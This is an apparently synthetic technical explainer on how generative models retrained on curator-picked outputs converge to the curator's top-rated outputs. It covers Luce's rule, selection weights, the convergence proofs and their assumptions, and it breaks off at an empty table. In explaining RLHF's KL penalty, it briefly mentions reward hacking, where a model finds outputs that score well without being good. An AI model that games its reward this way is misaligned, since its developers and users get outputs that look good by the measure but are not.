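# Convergence of Reward-Curated Retraining Loops to the Curator's Preferences

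## What is a reward-curated retraining loop?

In a reward-curated retraining loop, a generative model (a program that produces images, text or other data) makes several candidates, a curator picks a favourite, and developers train the next version of the model on the favourites. The cycle then repeats with the new version. The curator can be one person, a crowd of users, or a second program that scores outputs. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) proved that, under idealised assumptions, the cycle converges to a model that produces only the outputs the curator likes best, out of those the first version could already produce.

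The loop can happen without anyone intending it. For example, a developer completes one round by training on AI-generated pictures from the web after web users have kept only the good ones.

### Four pictures, one enlargement

The motivating case is Midjourney, a commercial image generator that people use through a public channel on the chat platform Discord. A user types a prompt, and the service returns four pictures. The user picks one and asks for a larger, "upscaled" version.

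Sun, Pan and colleagues (2023) downloaded the public history of that channel and turned it into *JourneyDB*, a dataset of 4,692,751 pictures with their prompts. According to Ferbach and colleagues, the dataset includes only upscaled pictures, so each one was chosen over three others.

Sun and colleagues built JourneyDB to test how well models understand generated images, but it has also been used to train image generators. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis via Next-Token Prediction* (2024) presents D-JEPA·T2I, an image generator whose training set of more than a billion images included JourneyDB. Its developers were cautious about including JourneyDB because they suspected that too much synthetic data would make the model's outputs less varied. They also removed every image that scored below 5.0 on an automatic predictor of aesthetic appeal, so a program did this curation instead of a person.

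This example isn't strictly a closed loop, because Midjourney's pictures were used to train someone else's model. The theory assumes a closed loop, in which one line of models both produces the candidates and learns from the picks.

### Models as distributions

The theory treats a generative model as a probability distribution over possible outputs and ignores its architecture, weights and training techniques. We write p(x) for the probability that the model produces output x. For images, which form a continuum, p(x) is strictly a probability density. The first model is p₀, and the model after t rounds of retraining is pₜ.

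Training means maximum likelihood, which picks the distribution p that maximizes the average of log p(x) over the training data. Probabilities sum to one, so raising p on one output means lowering it on others, and the best compromise is to match how often each output occurs in the data. With unlimited data from a distribution q and no restrictions on p, the best p is q itself.

The quickest way to see this uses the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler), a measure of how far one distribution lies from another:

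KL(q‖p) = the average of log( q(x) / p(x) ) over outputs x drawn from q

The KL divergence KL(q‖p) is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. Its definition can be rearranged to show that, over data from q, the average of log p(x) equals the average of log q(x) minus KL(q‖p). The first term doesn't depend on p, so maximising likelihood is the same as minimising KL(q‖p), and the minimum is at p = q.

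KL divergence is not symmetric, and the order of its arguments matters later. Suppose q produces two pictures equally often and p produces them 90% and 10% of the time. Then KL(q‖p) is 0.51, while KL(p‖q) is 0.37. If p never produces the second picture, KL(q‖p) becomes infinite, but KL(p‖q) only rises to 0.69.

### How the curator chooses

The theory represents the curator's taste by a reward r(x), a number that is higher the more the curator likes x. A curator facing two candidates doesn't always pick the one with the higher reward. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons, gives the odds:

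probability that x₁ beats x₂ = e^r(x₁) / ( e^r(x₁) + e^r(x₂) )

A candidate's chance of winning depends only on the difference between the two rewards. If the rewards are equal, each candidate wins half the time. A candidate whose reward is one point higher wins 73% of the time, and one whose reward is three points higher wins 95% of the time.

Luce's rule, after R. Duncan Luce, extends this to K candidates. The curator picks candidate x_k with probability

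e^r(x_k) / ( e^r(x₁) + … + e^r(x_K) )

Say the four pictures have rewards 2, 1, 1 and 0. The user then enlarges the best one about 53% of the time, each of the middle two about 20%, and the worst about 7%. Under this rule, the relative odds of two candidates don't depend on the other candidates. This makes proofs easier, but it isn't always true of people's choices.

The scale of r determines how decisive the curator is. If every reward in the example were multiplied by ten, the curator would pick the best picture almost every time. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, keep rewards between −1 and 1 and put the scale into a separate factor, τ, while Ferbach and colleagues leave it inside r.

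The curator in Ferbach and colleagues' paper follows Luce's rule, and so sometimes selects the worst of the four pictures. The convergence result holds despite that noise. Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025), in *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*, misleadingly describe the curator in this earlier theory as noise-free, always selecting the best picture.

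### One round of the loop

Starting from the current model pₜ, a round goes like this:

1. Draw K candidates independently from pₜ.
2. Have the curator pick one of them, x̂, by Luce's rule.
3. Repeat the first two steps until there is a large dataset of picks.
4. Train the next model, pₜ₊₁, by maximum likelihood on the picks, either alone or mixed with reference data.

In the Midjourney case K is 4, the user is the curator, x̂ is the upscaled picture, and JourneyDB is the dataset of picks.

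Reference data are real data, or samples from a fixed earlier model such as p₀, that go into the training set every round. Write α for the reference share, the fraction of each round's training data that is reference data. Then pₜ₊₁ is the distribution p that maximises

α × (average of log p(x) over reference data) + (1 − α) × (average of log p(x̂) over the picks)

Setting α = 0 gives the purely curated loop. Papers use different notation for the mix. Ferbach and colleagues use a parameter λ with α = 1/(1+λ), so half the data is reference data when λ = 1 and none is when λ is infinite. Wei and colleagues use η for the curated share, so α = 1 − η.

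Given unlimited data and a free choice of p, the fact about maximum likelihood above solves step 4 immediately. The next model is simply the mixture it trained on:

pₜ₊₁(x) = α p_ref(x) + (1 − α) pₜ(x) H(x)

Here p_ref is the distribution of the reference data, and H(x) is the selection weight, the factor by which one round of curation multiplies the probability of x. H(x) is above one for outputs that win more than their share of contests and below one for the rest.

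Midjourney's four pictures are alternative responses to one prompt, whereas the formulas have K draws from a single distribution and don't include a prompt. The simplest reading is that the formulas describe the loop for one prompt at a time.

Developers who want a model to follow people's preferences usually go about it more directly, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They collect comparisons between pairs of outputs, fit a reward function r to them, and then adjust the model to maximise

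(average of r(x) over outputs of p) − β KL(p‖p₀)

where p₀ is the model they started from and β > 0 sets the price of moving away from it. The KL penalty is there to discourage reward hacking, where a model finds outputs that score well without being good, and to stop the model from losing abilities it had. The curated loop contains no such objective. Its training step uses neither the reward function nor the losing candidates, only a pile of winners. That is why Ferbach and colleagues found it surprising that the two procedures turn out to be closely connected.

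### Loops without a curator

Research on retraining loops began with loops in which nobody selects the model's outputs. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, repeatedly fine-tuned a small language model on text generated by its predecessor. When they kept none of the original data, the model's perplexity on real text (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) rose from 20 to 28. Performance degraded only slightly if they kept a random 10% of that data. In model collapse, their name for the general phenomenon, rare outputs vanish first, and eventually the model produces nearly the same thing every time.

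Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*, found the same kind of decline in image models, and came closest to the curated loop. They noted that people tend to cherry-pick good samples before publishing them, and simulated this with a setting that biases sampling towards a model's most typical outputs. Increasing this bias kept image quality steady but made variety disappear even faster. This is a form of selection, but it favours what the model already produces most rather than what a curator prefers.

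Real data helps, but researchers have since disagreed about how much is enough. Bertrand, Bose and colleagues (2023), in *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models*, proved that the loop is stable if the first model is good enough and each round keeps a large enough proportion of the original data. Alemohammad and colleagues found instead that a fixed set of real data only delays the decline, and that each round needs fresh real data. The experiments aren't directly comparable because Alemohammad and colleagues trained every model from scratch, while Bertrand and colleagues continued training the previous model.

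*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) pointed to another way to avoid collapse, which is to add each round's synthetic data to the existing data instead of replacing the old data. It listed human filtering of the generated data as a topic for future study.

The most recent result is even more encouraging. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (Turgeman and Tirer, 2026) analyses a simple case in which the model is a bell curve that someone refits to a growing pool of real and generated points, without knowing which are which. The estimate converges to the truth if each new batch contains a fixed share of real data, however small. It still converges if that share shrinks to zero slowly enough. But once more than half of each batch is synthetic, the estimate of the mean converges more slowly than it would on purely real data, and the slowdown increases without limit as the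 synthetic share grows.

These uncurated loops degrade because each model learns from a finite sample, fits it imperfectly, and passes its errors on to the next. Without those errors, and with α = 0, every generation of an uncurated loop would be identical to the first, because the best fit to data from pₜ is pₜ. In a curated loop, the model changes even when training is perfect, because selection changes the data.

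Curation also changes the loop's outcome. Shumailov and colleagues showed that when a model with finitely many possible outputs retrains on its own finite samples, it eventually produces only one output, selected at random according to the model's initial probabilities. In the curated loop, the reward determines which outputs remain.

### The theorem, and what it assumes

Ferbach and colleagues' main result covers the purely curated loop (α = 0) with any K ≥ 2. Let r_max be the highest reward among the first model's outputs, and call the outputs that reach it the maximisers. If p₀ gives the maximisers positive probability, then over successive rounds pₜ converges to p∞, which is p₀ restricted to the maximisers and rescaled to sum to one. The probability of all other outputs and the variance of the reward both fall to zero.

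Curation never adds outputs, so the final model, p∞, can never produce an output that the first model couldn't, however highly the curator would rate it. Curation also preserves the relative probabilities of outputs with equal reward. If the first model produced picture A 2% of the time and picture B 1% of the time, and only these two pictures earn the maximum reward, the final model produces A two thirds of the time and B one third.

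pₜ converges to p∞ in KL divergence, meaning KL(p∞‖pₜ) → 0. The reverse divergence, KL(pₜ‖p∞), is infinite in every round unless the first model produced only maximisers, because pₜ always gives some probability to worse outputs that have zero probability under p∞.

The proof is a population-level analysis, which means it works with whole probability distributions and ignores the errors of learning from samples. Shumailov and colleagues attribute model collapse to three kinds of error: finite samples, models of limited flexibility, and imperfect training procedures. The first three assumptions below rule out these errors. The last two concern the curator and the data.

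- The dataset of picks is unlimited, so frequencies in the data equal probabilities. This is about the number of contests. The number of candidates in each contest, K, can stay small. Some related results do let K go to infinity as well, which Zhao and colleagues concede no human curator could manage.
- The model can represent any distribution whatsoever. A real network has a fixed size and can't.
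- Training finds the exact maximum of the likelihood. Falahati, Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, who use the same update, spell out both this assumption and the one about representing any distribution.
- There is one reward, the same for every user and every round. Wei and colleagues object that people's tastes shift with what they see, and cite evidence that biased AI writing assistants change their users' opinions on the subject they are writing about.
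- Each round's picks replace those of the round before. On the actual web old pictures stay up, and Turgeman and Tirer describe accumulation as the setting that researchers generally consider more realistic.

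## What does one round of curation do to the model?

Under these assumptions, and without reference data, one round of the loop multiplies the probability of each output x by its selection weight H(x). To find H(x), we need the probability that the curator picks x.

### Deriving the update

The current model, p, generates K candidates, numbered 1 to K. The pick is x if candidate 1 is x and wins, or candidate 2 is x and wins, and so on. Only one candidate can win, so these K events are mutually exclusive and their probabilities add up. The events are equally likely because every candidate comes from the same model and Luce's rule doesn't depend on their order. The probability that the pick is x is therefore K times the probability that candidate 1 is x and wins.

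Candidate 1 is x with probability p(x). Let S be the sum of e^r over the other K − 1 candidates. By Luce's rule, candidate 1 then wins with probability e^r(x) / (e^r(x) + S). S varies from contest to contest, so we average over it:

probability that the pick is x = p(x) H(x), where H(x) = E[ K e^r(x) / ( e^r(x) + S ) ]

E[…] stands for the average over draws from p.

The remaining step is training. Exact maximum likelihood reproduces the distribution of the training data, which here is the distribution of the picks:

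p_next(x) = p(x) H(x)

For this step, Zhao and colleagues add the technical condition that the starting distribution has finite entropy. Without it, the average log-likelihood might not be finite, and then there would be no well-defined best fit.

The losing candidates still affect the result through S, because they determine how often x wins.

If the curator chose at random, each candidate would win with probability 1/K. H(x) is the chance that x wins a contest it has entered, divided by 1/K. With four candidates, an output that wins 40% of its contests has H = 1.6 and becomes 1.6 times as common. (Falahati and colleagues describe H itself as the expected win probability, which is off by the factor K.)

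### Properties of the selection weight

Later arguments rely on four facts about H, and each follows quickly from the formula.

- H depends on x only through r(x). Two outputs with the same reward grow or shrink by the same factor, however different they look.
- H rises with the reward. For any fixed S > 0, the fraction z / (z + S) increases with z, and averaging over S preserves the order.
- H averages to one under p. The sum of p(x) H(x) over all outputs is the total probability of the picks, which is one. So some outputs can gain only if others lose, and if all outputs have the same reward, nothing changes.
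- H is always below K, because the fraction inside the average is always below one.

The average over S makes H awkward to compute by hand, but there is a simple lower bound. It appears in *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025), which studies a way of choosing among n responses when a model is in use, without any retraining. The selection rule is Luce's rule with an adjustable temperature, and at temperature one it is identical to K-choice curation. Since 1/(e^r(x) + S) is a convex function of S, replacing S by its average can only lower the result:

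H(x) ≥ K e^r(x) / ( e^r(x) + (K − 1) E[e^r] )

The right-hand side is above one exactly when e^r(x) is above E[e^r]. So for every K ≥ 2, any output whose e^r is above the model's current average is certain to become more common.

### The average reward can't fall

Let f be any increasing function. After one round, the average of f(r) is the average of f(r) H under the old model. Because H averages to one, the change is

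E[ f(r) H ] − E[ f(r) ] E[ H ]

which is the covariance of f(r) and H under p. To see that it can't be negative, draw two outputs x and y independently from p and multiply f(r(x)) − f(r(y)) by H(x) − H(y). Both differences follow the order of the rewards, so they never have opposite signs, and the product is never negative. The average of this product is twice the covariance.

One round of curation therefore never lowers the average of an increasing function of the reward, provided the averages are finite. It raises the average if the function is strictly increasing and the model produces outputs with different rewards.

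Taking f(r) = r shows that the average reward never falls. Taking f to be 1 above a threshold and 0 below it shows that the share of outputs above any given threshold never falls. Ferbach and colleagues prove the threshold result separately, by counting winners above and below the threshold, and also prove the case f(r) = e^r. Both results follow from the covariance argument.

### When the curator sees many candidates

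For large K the formula becomes much simpler. Divide the top and bottom of the fraction by K:

H(x) = E[ e^r(x) / ( e^r(x)/K + S/K ) ]

As K grows, the candidate's own term e^r(x)/K vanishes. S/K is essentially an average of e^r over many independent draws, so by the law of large numbers it settles at E[e^r]. If E[e^r] is finite, the limit is

H(x) → e^r(x) / E[e^r]

The next model is then an exponential tilt of the current one, the same form as the solution of KL-regularised RLHF with β = 1.

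Under Luce's rule, the curator chooses at random with probability proportional to e^r, so it may not pick the best candidate even from an unlimited pool. A huge pool removes only the randomness in which candidates are sampled.

The limit also gives an exact formula for one round's progress. The new average of e^r is E[e^2r] / E[e^r], so the gain is

Var(e^r) / E[e^r]

Zhao and colleagues state this as a lower bound on the gain. The gain depends on how much reward varies across the model's outputs. A model whose outputs all have nearly the same reward barely improves, because the curator has little to choose between.

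Two results bound the error from using the limit when K is finite. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* bounds the KL divergence from the tilted distribution to the actual next model by log(1 + V/K), where V is Var(e^r) divided by the square of E[e^r]. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, the divergence is at most 0.27/K, or about 0.07 for four candidates. Falahati and colleagues bound the error in H, for outputs close to the maximum reward, by a term of order √(log K / K).

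### An example with two outputs

Suppose the model can produce only two outputs, a good one with probability p and a bad one with probability 1 − p. Their rewards differ by g.

With K = 2, the curator picks the good output in two cases. Either both candidates are good, which has probability p², or there is one of each, which has probability 2p(1 − p), and the good one wins, which has probability e^g / (e^g + 1). Adding these up and simplifying gives

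p_next = p + p(1 − p) tanh(g/2)

With unlimited K, the good output's selection weight is e^g times the bad one's, so each round multiplies the odds p/(1 − p) by e^g.

If g = 1 and the good output starts at 10%, then tanh(g/2) is 0.462 and e^g is 2.72. For K = 4, the number of candidates in the Midjourney case, we can compute H directly by averaging over the possible sets of the other three candidates.

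| Share of the good output | K = 2 | K = 4 | Unlimited K |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| After round 1 | 14.2% | 17.7% | 23.2% |
| After round 2 | 19.8% | 29.9% | 45.1% |
| After round 3 | 27.1% | 46.3% | 69.1% |

The variance of the reward in this example is p(1 − p). With K = 2, it rises from 0.09 to 0.12 in the first round and keeps rising until the probability of the good output nears 50%. So although curation makes the reward variance vanish in the long run, the variance rises at first when good outputs start out rare.

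The example also shows that the bound on the distance to the large-K limit is loose. In the first round, the divergence from the tilted distribution is 0.029 for K = 2 and 0.009 for K = 4, while the bound gives 0.092 and 0.047. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* uses a two-output case to argue that its bound is sharp, but its formula for that case is wrong. For K = 2 the formula gives 0.097, which is over three times the true divergence and exceeds the paper's upper bound. With a fixed, finite set of outputs, the error in H shrinks like 1/K, and the KL divergence between two nearby distributions scales with the square of their difference, so the divergence should shrink like 1/K², faster than the paper's 1/K.

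### Why a small K restrains selection

The curator can only choose among the outputs the model samples. If each output has a 10% chance of being good and the curator picks from two candidates, 81% of pairs contain two bad outputs and 1% contain two good ones. The curator can choose a good output over a bad one only in the remaining 18%. With four candidates, this rises to 34%.

This limit applies even to a perfect curator. Someone who always picks the better of two candidates would raise the good output from 10% to 19% in one round, while the noisy curator with unlimited candidates raises it to 23.2%.

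The general version of this limit is the fact that H stays below K: no output can more than double its probability in a round when K = 2, or more than quadruple it when K = 4. If the rewards span a limited range R, there is a tighter cap. Each rival's e^r is then at least e^(−R) times that of x, so

H(x) ≤ K / ( 1 + (K − 1) e^(−R) )

For R = 1, the cap is 1.46 with two candidates, 1.90 with four, and 2.72 with unlimited candidates.

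The cap on H also limits how far the whole model can move. KL(p_next‖p) is the average of log H over the picks, so it can't exceed the logarithm of the cap. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) proves this bound for choosing among K candidates by Luce's rule. However large the reward differences, the divergence stays below log K, which is 1.39 for four candidates. For a curator who always takes the best candidate, the paper cites a tighter bound from earlier work, log K − 1 + 1/K, or 0.64 for four.

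Ferbach and colleagues describe a small K as a form of regularisation. It slows selection but doesn't stop it, because it limits growth only within each round. An output's probability can grow by a factor of at most K^t over t rounds, so ten rounds with K = 2 allow a 1,024-fold increase.

### How fast a worse output loses ground

The odds between two outputs change by the same factor every round if the number of candidates, K, is unlimited, but with finite K the factor depends on what else the model produces. In the example with K = 2, a round multiplies the good output's odds by 1.46 when the model very rarely produces it and by 1.86 when the model almost always produces it.

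Wei and colleagues provide a bound that holds for any model. With their scaling (rewards between −1 and 1, and a separate factor τ), the curator chooses in proportion to e^(τr). If the reward of x exceeds that of y by at least g, then

H(y) / H(x) ≤ 1 − (1 − e^(−τg)) (K − 1) / ( e^(2τ) + K − 1 )

The left-hand side is the factor by which one round multiplies the odds of y against x. The right-hand side is always below one, so these odds fall every round by at least a fixed proportion. With τ = 1 and g = 1, the bound is 0.925 for K = 2 and 0.817 for K = 4, and it approaches e^(−1) = 0.368 as K grows. In the first round of the two-output example, the actual factors are 0.67 for K = 2 and 0.52 for K = 4, so the bound is quite conservative.

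To prove it, fix a set of rivals, let S be the sum of their e^(τr), and write a and b for the values of e^(τr) at x and y. The chance that y beats these rivals, divided by the chance that x does, is

1 − ( (a − b)/a ) × ( S/(b + S) )

The first fraction is at least 1 − e^(−τg), because of the reward gap. The second is smallest when y is as strong as possible and the rivals are as weak as possible, which means b = e^τ and S = (K − 1)e^(−τ). Substituting these values gives the bound. It holds for every set of rivals, so it still holds after we average the two chances over all sets. (The published proof equates the ratio of these averages with the average of the ratios. That isn't true in general, but the result survives.)

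The worst case in this proof is realistic. Early in the loop, good and excellent outputs may both be rare, and nearly all the outputs they are compared with are poor. Both then win almost every comparison, so curation hardly separates them. For example, let K = 2 and give x a reward of 1, y a reward of 0, and all other outputs a reward of −1. With τ = 1, x wins 88% of its comparisons and y wins 73%. With τ = 5, x wins over 99.99% and y wins 99.3%. The more decisive curator (τ = 5) removes poor outputs faster, but is slower to separate excellent outputs from good ones until they become common enough to be compared with each other.

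## Why does the loop converge to the reward's maximisers?

Curation makes the better outputs more common, but worse ones could persist if the gains shrank so fast that the average reward stalled below the maximum. Ferbach and colleagues rule this out by tying each round's gain to how much the rewards still vary. The average therefore keeps rising as long as the model produces both good and bad outputs.

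Their proof works with e^r rather than r because Luce's rule uses e^r. Here u(x) = e^r(x) is the exponential reward of an output, and M = e^r_max is its highest value among the first model's outputs. There is no reference data (α = 0).

### The gain in one round

Take one contest between K candidates with exponential rewards u₁, …, u_K, and let U be their sum. Candidate i wins with probability u_i / U, so the winner's exponential reward is on average

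(u₁² + … + u_K²) / U

A candidate picked at random would average U/K. Subtracting this gives

gain in one contest = [ sum over pairs i < j of (u_i − u_j)² ] / (K U)

As a check on the algebra, multiplying out the squares gives K(u₁² + … + u_K²) − U² for the sum over pairs. This symmetrisation step in the proof treats all K candidates alike instead of following a single one, and turns the gain into a sum of squares, which can't be negative.

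For example, four pictures with rewards 2, 1, 1 and 0 have exponential rewards of about 7.39, 2.72, 2.72 and 1. The exponential reward averages 3.46 for a random pick and 5.09 for the curator's pick, a gain of 1.63.

The next step is to average over contests. For two independent draws, the average of (u_i − u_j)² is twice the variance of u, and there are K(K − 1)/2 pairs. The sum U is at most KM, since no candidate exceeds M. Putting KM in the denominator can only make the fraction smaller, so

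E_{t+1}[u] − E_t[u] ≥ ((K − 1)/K) × Var_t(u) / M

where E_t and Var_t are the average and variance under pₜ.

In the appendix of the preprint by Ferbach and colleagues, this step has ≤ instead of ≥, which would make it an upper bound on the gain. The published version has the same misprint, but the lemma itself has the right sign in both.

In the earlier example, the two outputs have rewards 1 and 0, and the good one starts at 10%. For K = 2, the bound is 0.049 and the actual gain is 0.071. The bound is about 68% of the gain however common the good output is, because only contests between a good and a bad output contribute to the gain, and in those the sum U is e + 1, while the bound uses 2e.

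### Fisher's theorem

With unlimited K, as the previous section showed, the gain is exactly Var(u) / E[u]. In the two-output example this is 0.227.

Population geneticists know this formula as a version of Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection. Ronald Fisher, a statistician and evolutionary biologist, stated in 1930 that the rate of increase in a population's fitness equals its genetic variance in fitness. To see the match, think of each output as a genotype, its probability as the genotype's frequency, and u as its fitness, meaning its average number of offspring. A round of curation is then one generation of asexual reproduction without mutation. Each type's frequency gets multiplied by its fitness and divided by the mean fitness. Dividing the gain by E[u] brings it even closer to Fisher's wording:

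relative gain = Var(u) / E[u]² = Var( u / E[u] )

The proportional increase in mean fitness equals the variance of relative fitness.

There is also a continuous version, which involves r itself. Let the model at time s be proportional to p₀(x) e^(s r(x)), so that whole numbers s = 1, 2, 3… give the models after each round. Differentiating the average reward with respect to s gives

rate of change of E[r] = E[r²] − E[r]² = Var(r)

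Here r plays the part of a growth rate.

Biologists have debated how to apply Fisher's theorem to real populations, where environments change and sexual reproduction breaks up combinations of genes. The loop has neither complication, because the reward stays fixed and exact training copies the picks perfectly.

With finite K, the gain no longer equals variance over mean, but it is still the covariance of u and H. This is an instance of the Price equation from evolutionary theory, in which selection changes a trait's average by the trait's covariance with relative fitness.

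### Why the average reaches its ceiling

The average of u can't exceed M, so the total gain over all rounds is at most M − E₀[u]. Adding up the lower bounds on the gains therefore gives

sum of Var_t(u) over all rounds ≤ (K/(K − 1)) × M × (M − E₀[u])

An infinite series can have a finite sum only if its terms go to zero, so the variance of u goes to zero. It can't shrink as slowly as 1/t, because the sum of 1/t is infinite.

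In the two-output example with K = 2, the bound on the sum is 8.41. The actual sum is 5.75, which we can compute exactly because each round increases p by tanh(1/2) times p(1 − p).

Vanishing reward variance alone doesn't show that the loop converges to the maximisers, because a model whose outputs were all equally mediocre would also have no variance. The proof rules out this case with a result from the previous section, that the share of outputs above any given reward threshold never falls.

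Pick a small ε > 0 and consider the outputs with u ≥ M − ε. The first model gives them some positive probability δ, by the definition of M, and their share never drops below δ. Now suppose that the average of u is still at or below M − 2ε. These top outputs then lie at least ε above the average, so the variance is at least ε²δ, and the round raises the average by at least

((K − 1)/K) × ε²δ / M

This amount doesn't shrink from round to round, so the increase can happen only finitely many times before the average passes M − 2ε. The average never falls, so it stays above that level. Since ε can be as small as we like, E_t[u] converges to M.

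The published argument has a small error. It defines the top outputs by r ≥ r_max − ε, but the variance bound requires their u to be within ε of its maximum, which can fail when r_max is positive. Adding the same constant to every reward changes none of the curator's choices, so we can fix this by setting r_max to zero. Then r ≥ −ε implies u ≥ 1 − ε.

### From e^r back to r

So far this result is about the average of e^r, and a higher average of e^r doesn't always mean a higher average of r. For example, a model whose outputs have reward 2 half the time and −1 the other half has a higher average e^r than a model whose outputs all have reward 1 (3.88 against 2.72), but a lower average reward (0.5 against 1).

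Curation can't lower the average of r while raising the average of e^r, because the covariance argument in the previous section covers every increasing function of the reward, including r itself.

The average of r also reaches its maximum. This is easiest to see if all rewards are at least some r_min. The exponential function then has a slope of at least e^r_min over the whole range of rewards, which gives

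r_max − E_t[r] ≤ (M − E_t[u]) / e^r_min

Var_t(r) ≤ Var_t(u) / e^(2 r_min)

Both right-hand sides go to zero. If some rewards are extremely low, these bounds become very weak, because e^r is nearly the same for a reward of −10 as for one of −1,000. The limit still holds for the average of r as long as the first model's average reward is finite.

### Where the loop can come to rest

A fixed point of the loop is a distribution that a round of curation leaves unchanged. Ferbach and colleagues prove that these are exactly the distributions whose outputs all have the same reward.

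One direction is immediate, since H = 1 everywhere if all rewards are equal. For the other direction, suppose the model produces outputs with different rewards. Some contests then include candidates with different values of u, so the sum of squares is positive and the average of u rises. The distribution has therefore changed.

For unbounded rewards, their proof fails if the averages of e^r that it compares are both infinite. We can avoid this by instead averaging a bounded increasing function of u = e^r, such as u/(1 + u), whose average also rises whenever the rewards differ.

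The loop has many fixed points, and most of them are bad. For example, a model whose pictures are all equally terrible never improves. But if even one picture in a thousand is better, the loop moves away from this state, because better pictures make up a larger share of the curated data than of the model's output.

### From near the top to exactly the top

The average of u can approach M even if the model never produces a maximiser, because the probability might move each round to outputs closer to the maximum but still below it. Ferbach and colleagues prove convergence to p∞, the first model p₀ restricted to the maximisers, assuming that p₀ gives the maximisers positive probability.

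Let mₜ be the probability of the maximisers after t rounds, so m₀ > 0. They all have the same reward and hence the same selection weight, so curation rescales them together. For every maximiser x,

pₜ(x) = mₜ p∞(x)

Substituting this into the definition of KL divergence gives

KL(p∞‖pₜ) = log(1/mₜ)

The divergence goes to zero exactly when mₜ goes to one, so to prove the theorem we only need to show that mₜ goes to one. In the two-output example with K = 4, the good output's share rises from 10% to 46.3% in three rounds, so the divergence falls from 2.30 to 0.77.

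To show that mₜ goes to one, Ferbach and colleagues compare the maximisers with the band of outputs whose rewards are within ε of the maximum, which includes the maximisers. Let h be the maximisers' selection weight in some round. Their share grows by mₜ(h − 1). The band's share grows by at most h − 1, since no output in it has a larger selection weight. So whenever the band gains probability, the maximisers gain at least m₀ times as much.

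Now suppose that mₜ is at most 1 − δ in some round:

1. Make the band so narrow that its non-maximisers currently have a total probability of at most δ/4. The whole band then has at most 1 − 3δ/4.
2. The average of u is converging to M, so the band's share must eventually exceed 1 − δ/2. By then it has gained at least δ/4.
3. Over the same rounds, the maximisers have gained at least m₀δ/4.

If mₜ is still at most 1 − δ, repeat the argument with a narrower band. Each repetition adds at least m₀δ/4 to a probability that can't exceed one, so there can only be finitely many. Hence mₜ eventually exceeds 1 − δ, however small δ is. (The published proof reverses an inequality in step 2 and drops the factor m₀ at the end, but neither mistake affects the conclusion.)

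Zhao and colleagues found a shorter route. No output ever has a larger selection weight than the maximisers, and the maximisers' share can grow by a total factor of at most 1/m₀ before it reaches one. So for every output and every round,

pₜ(x) ≤ p₀(x) / m₀

If the maximisers start at 5% of outputs and those in a band of rewards just below them start at 0.1%, the band's share can never exceed 2%. Narrowing the band makes this cap as small as we like, and the share of outputs below the band falls to zero as the average reward approaches its maximum.

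The same observation gives another proof that the average gets there. The maximisers' selection weights are never below one, and their product over all rounds is at most 1/m₀, so they must approach one. But by the lower bound on H from the previous section, these weights are at least

K / ( 1 + (K − 1) E_t[u]/M )

With K = 2, if the average stayed at 90% of M, the maximisers' share would grow by at least 5% every round, which can't go on forever. Zhao and colleagues needed this kind of argument because they study noisier curators, to which Ferbach and colleagues' lemma on the gain doesn't apply.

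They also show that KL(p∞‖pₜ) never rises from one round to the next. This follows from the formula above, since mₜ never falls.

### What goes wrong without the assumptions

The covariance argument requires only that the averages exist, but the ceiling argument requires the reward to have an upper bound.

Suppose that rewards under the first model follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, which has no upper bound. With unlimited K, each round multiplies the distribution by e^r and rescales it, which raises the mean by 1 and leaves the variance at 1. The average reward is 50 after 50 rounds and keeps rising indefinitely, while the variance never collapses.

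Ferbach and colleagues consider an upper bound on the reward reasonable for images. Pixel values lie in a fixed range, so any continuous reward on images has a maximum.

The assumption that the maximisers have positive probability is more demanding. Suppose the first model's rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 10. The upper bound is 10, the average of u converges to e^10, and the variance converges to zero. But a reward of exactly 10 has probability zero, so p₀ cannot be restricted to the maximisers.

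No other distribution is the limit in KL divergence either. If a distribution q gives probability to outputs below the maximum, it can't be the limit, because the loop's probability for those outputs goes to zero. If q gives probability only to maximisers, KL(q‖pₜ) is infinite in every round, since pₜ gives them none. The model concentrates on outputs with rewards ever closer to the maximum, without converging in KL divergence to any distribution over images.

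This is normal when a continuous reward has a single best image. In one experiment, Ferbach and colleagues therefore made the reward flat within a fixed distance of its peak, so that the predicted limit was a region instead of a point.

They also assume that the model has a probability density, which suits images but not text. The proof does not depend on this assumption, and Zhao and colleagues use a more general framework that includes discrete outputs.

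The proof relies on other idealisations. The update pₜ₊₁ = pₜH requires unlimited data and exact training. With a finite dataset, the maximisers' share can fall by chance, and rare maximisers can disappear entirely. Adding up the gains requires the same reward in every round, and Falahati and colleagues show that curation with several reward functions can prevent the collapse. The proof also covers a single model that learns only from its own outputs, whereas *When and How Human Curation Backfires* analyses models that train on each other's outputs.

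### The best of what the first model could do

Every selection weight is above zero, so outputs disappear only in the limit. New outputs never appear, so r_max may be well below the highest reward the curator could give. Suppose a curator would give watercolours a reward of 10, but the first model paints only in oils, and its best oils earn 5. The loop converges to those oils. At that point the curator is comparing only pictures with equal rewards, and the data don't show that the curator would prefer watercolours.

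If the first model produced watercolours one time in a billion, the theorem would instead predict that only watercolours remain in the limit. The limit can therefore depend on differences in p₀ that no realistic sample would detect.

### Variance can rise before it vanishes

The theorem limits the variance summed over all rounds, but the variance can still rise in individual rounds. In the two-output example, it rose until the good output's share was near 50%.

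In the continuous version of the loop, the derivative of Var(r) with respect to s is the third central moment, the average cubed deviation of the reward from its mean. This is positive when most outputs have a low reward and a few have a much higher one, so the variance rises at first when good outputs are rare.

The variance can even rise again after almost vanishing. Suppose there are three levels of reward. About 99% of the first model's outputs have reward 0, 1% have reward 1, and one in a billion has reward 2. With unlimited K, each round multiplies the three shares by 1, e and e² and rescales them:

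| Round | Reward 0 | Reward 1 | Reward 2 | Variance of r |
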